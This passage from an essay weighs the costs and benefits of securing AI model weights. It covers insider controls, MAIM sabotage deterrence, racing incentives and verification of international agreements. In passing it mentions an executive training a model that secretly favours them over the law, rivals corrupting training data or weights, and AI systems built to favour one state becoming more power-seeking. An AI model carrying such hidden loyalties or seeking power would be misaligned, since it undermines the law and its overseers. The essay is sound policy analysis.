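Weight security also makes some plots harder. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists internal information security and alignment audits among the safeguards that seem quite tractable, because they can prevent people from training AI to advance their own interests. For instance, under SL5's two-person rules, an executive who wanted a model that secretly favoured the executive's orders over the law would need an accomplice.

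How well such rules work depends on who gives the approval. If a change to the model needed three approvals, and each approver had an independent 30% chance of refusing or reporting it, at least one would do so about 66% of the time. If the executive picked three loyal friends, that would almost never happen. A company's own rules therefore protect it better against a spy than against its chief executive, who can replace the people who enforce them. At least one of the approvers and whoever reads the logs have to answer to somebody outside the company.

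If a government owned the data centre, courts and legislators would also need to be able to find out what its agencies were doing with the model, and to stop them.

Theft is a poor substitute for these checks. A foreign government with a stolen copy might balance the power of the leader's country, but it wouldn't protect that country's citizens from a coup at home. That government could also use the copy to control its own citizens. Publishing the weights would spread power much more widely, but it would also allow the misuse already described. Governments could instead require the company to give legislatures, courts and several independent agencies access to equally capable models through an interface. These institutions could then use the models while the company kept the only copy of the weights.

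### Rivals who fear permanent inferiority

Securing model weights may reassure the country that does it but frighten its rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival's project that seems to be approaching superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of its system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

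Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage that could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project. It might then use insiders or hackers to corrupt the training data or the weights, so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the building. They place the theft of weights among the early steps, alongside covert sabotage.

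They want companies to protect weights from well-resourced terrorists and from insiders who would leak them for ideological reasons, which is roughly the purpose of SL3. They reject security meant to stop superpowers. It could take years of extreme focus, force companies to move staff to an isolated site, and drive away foreign researchers. They write that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They conclude that such measures would be ineffective and self-destructive, and would make sabotage more likely to escalate.

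Hendrycks and colleagues base the last part of their case on a comparison with missile defence. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might feel free to attack first, so in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortified data centres.

These objections are in some tension, since a rival has little to fear from a defence that doesn't work. They do suggest that rumours alone could cause alarm. Guarding weights is also different from fortifying a building. An output cap prevents a thief from copying the model but doesn't stop a missile or an attack on the power station. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves estimate that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A leader at SL5 would still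 be vulnerable to an attack from a determined state.

The more serious problem is that strong security would make an AI developer much less vulnerable to covert interference. A rival that could once read the staff's messages or sabotage a training run might have to choose between doing nothing and attacking openly, and in a crisis some governments would attack.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why deterrence is harder to maintain here than with nuclear weapons. In its nuclear case, a first strike is worth making only if the value of winning is above

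*(I + (1 − π) × D) / π*

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the attempt. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth more than 102 when *π* is 50%, and more than 910 when *π* is 10%. So the more certain the retaliation, the less tempting the strike.

In the paper's model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a country that wins with an aligned system becomes so dominant that the loser can't retaliate. The threat of retaliation therefore deters nobody from racing, and a country that waits does not make a catastrophe less likely. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is an attempt to deter racing with the threat of sabotage before anybody wins. Theft could have a similar effect, because a loser who can copy the winner's model doesn't stay behind for long.

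The short forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that secure weights may encourage both sides to race, because they make winning more valuable and losing worse. For example, suppose the winner gains $100 billion for every month in which it alone has AGI, and the loser loses the same amount. The difference between winning and losing is $400 billion if theft ends the monopoly after two months, but $1.8 trillion if security preserves it for nine. The post presents this as one plausible effect and doesn't claim that security is harmful overall.

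Securing weights probably encourages AI companies to race, but only modestly. They have raced for years even though a leading state could probably steal their weights, so the risk of theft evidently hasn't discouraged them much. Theft can also intensify a race by shrinking the leader's lead.

A rival's uncertainty about a project could be more dangerous than the size of the advantage at stake. Suppose a government would attack if it saw more than a 25% chance that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The true chance is 10%, and good intelligence would reveal this. If security shuts out its spies, the government might guess 30% and attack. Information about the project would help keep the peace here, and the government could get it without a copy of the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections for this purpose. They also want states to make clear in advance how they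 would respond to threatening projects, and to build data centres far from cities.

Leaving weights exposed for the sake of MAIM would also be risky, because MAIM may not last. *Against racing to AGI* points out that it works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and there is always a risk that one of them doesn't. The paper predicts that continued progress in chips and algorithms will make any such regime temporary. It also warns that states would want AI systems that strongly favoured them and policed their rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. But it says an open race would also raise the risk of escalation.

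*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows for a calmer outcome, in which the threat of sabotage alone is enough to make countries avoid provocative projects. It also says this kind of standoff may arise by default. If so, governments will have to manage it whatever they decide about securing weights. A country planning to move its best models to SL5 would be wise to arrange inspections first, so that its rivals can still monitor the project when it becomes most threatening.

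### Companies that feel safe enough to build

A company might build a dangerous model because it trusts its security. People sometimes drive faster in safer cars, and an AI company could similarly decide that a model too risky to build at SL3 is acceptable at SL5.

Suppose that, without strong security, building the model carries a 50% chance of a catastrophic theft and an independent 10% chance of some other disaster, or 55% overall. Strong security cuts the chance of such a theft to 20% and the total to 28%. If the company would build the model 90% of the time with strong security, the overall risk is about 25%. Going without strong security would be safer only if the company would then build the model less than about 46% of the time.

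So far, few companies seem to be that cautious. None is known to have reached SL4, the security level Anthropic recommends, yet all the leading developers are still building stronger models. Anthropic did delay a training run to develop new protections, which suggests that weak security can postpone a model by some weeks, but not that it will prevent one.

Anthropic's low rating for biological risk assumes that its safeguards work, apparently including its weight security. That is reasonable if the security does work, but a mistake about the security then leads to a mistake about whether the model is safe to build. Good security is also not evidence that a model is aligned. A company or regulator can reduce both problems by requiring two separate approvals before training: one for the security of the weights, from people who have tried to steal them, and one for the safety of the model, assuming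 nobody steals them.

### Keeping an international agreement

Countries that want to slow AI development together need to check that none of them is cheating. In a November 2024 study, Scher and Thiergart examined how countries such as the United States and China might do this. They considered three tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a model presented for testing is the one in use.

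Secure weights would help with many agreements, including any that limit what models may do after training. To enforce such limits, inspectors have to monitor every running copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring it closely. A single stolen copy elsewhere would defeat this arrangement. It could also break a pause, because a group outside the agreement could keep improving the best model after the members had agreed to stop.

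They also describe a situation that requires no agreement in the short term. If export controls and very strong weight security preserved the American lead, the US government could control frontier development through domestic law without fearing that it would happen elsewhere. That would be much simpler than a treaty, but such a lasting lead could also make China consider sabotage.

Tight security at a data centre can hide violations of an international agreement. The simplest way to verify an agreement is to send foreign inspectors into data centres to count the chips and set up cameras, but the SL5 draft keeps cameras out of protected rooms. A government could have the best-protected weights in the world and still offer no evidence of what it was doing with them.

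Some of the same equipment could serve both purposes if engineers arranged it differently. A strict cap on outgoing data would stop an enclave from joining a training run with another site, but the chips inside could still train a new model together. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between small groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly, but the links out of the group would carry only enough data to answer questions, which is too little for efficient training. A site that had to prove it was keeping to a pause would need both kinds of limit.

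Inspectors could also ask for a record of everything the chips had done and re-run a sample of the jobs. If 5% of the declared jobs were false, re-running 50 chosen at random would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% were false, the chance would be about 40%. To re-run a job, the inspectors need the code and often the weights, so it has to happen in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult. A country that can't protect its weights from visitors will be reluctant to let any in, which is another reason good security could make an agreement easier to reach.

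Other methods would reveal less. With confidential computing, both sides could approve a test in advance and run it on the model without either seeing the other's secrets, though existing chips may not be secure enough against a state. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector that would examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complied, but both countries would have to trust the inspector. Most of the methods in Scher and Thiergart's study need years of research before anyone can use them. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because physical access can often make up for missing technology, and whistleblowers and interviews can reveal many kinds of violation.

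None of this would reveal an undeclared site. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, while Scher and Thiergart think secret ones may be hard to find and would rather track the chips from the factory. Satellites would probably find a data centre as large as the world's biggest. But several smaller sites may be able to share a training run, and Scher and Thiergart mention 5,000 chips as an example of a small to medium amount of computing. At about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, a site with 5,000 chips would draw 7.5 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary industrial building. Tracking chips is therefore the safer basis for an agreement, although better algorithms will gradually allow cheats to do more with the chips they hide.

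### What outside oversight can and can't fix

Several of these objections apply only when the people guarding the weights are accountable to nobody else, but others apply to any expensive weight security, even when outsiders supervise it well.

| Objection | Whether it remains with outside oversight |
|---|---|
| The defences don't stop a leading state | Yes |
| Alignment is very easy and misuse is containable | Yes, for costly levels of security |
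| Alignment is nearly impossible | Yes, unless the overseer can make developers stop |
| The leader is careless | Mostly no, if the overseer can block training |
| A small group could seize power | Mostly no, if the overseer is independent of it |
| A rival fears permanent inferiority | Partly, even with foreign inspectors |
| The company builds because it feels safe | No, if building requires a separate safety approval |
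| A sealed site can hide violations | Partly, because cheats can use undeclared sites |

Domestic regulators can deal with a careless or power-hungry company, but they can't reassure a foreign government, which will suspect them of helping their own side. That government would need its own inspectors. Some of them would probably be spies, so all of them would have to work under escort and use only programs that both countries had approved.

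Even perfect inspection might not calm a rival. If the inspectors report that the leader is two years ahead and its weights are impossible to steal, they will confirm what the rival feared. The leader would then have to offer more than information, such as a share of the benefits or a verified limit on how far it would go.
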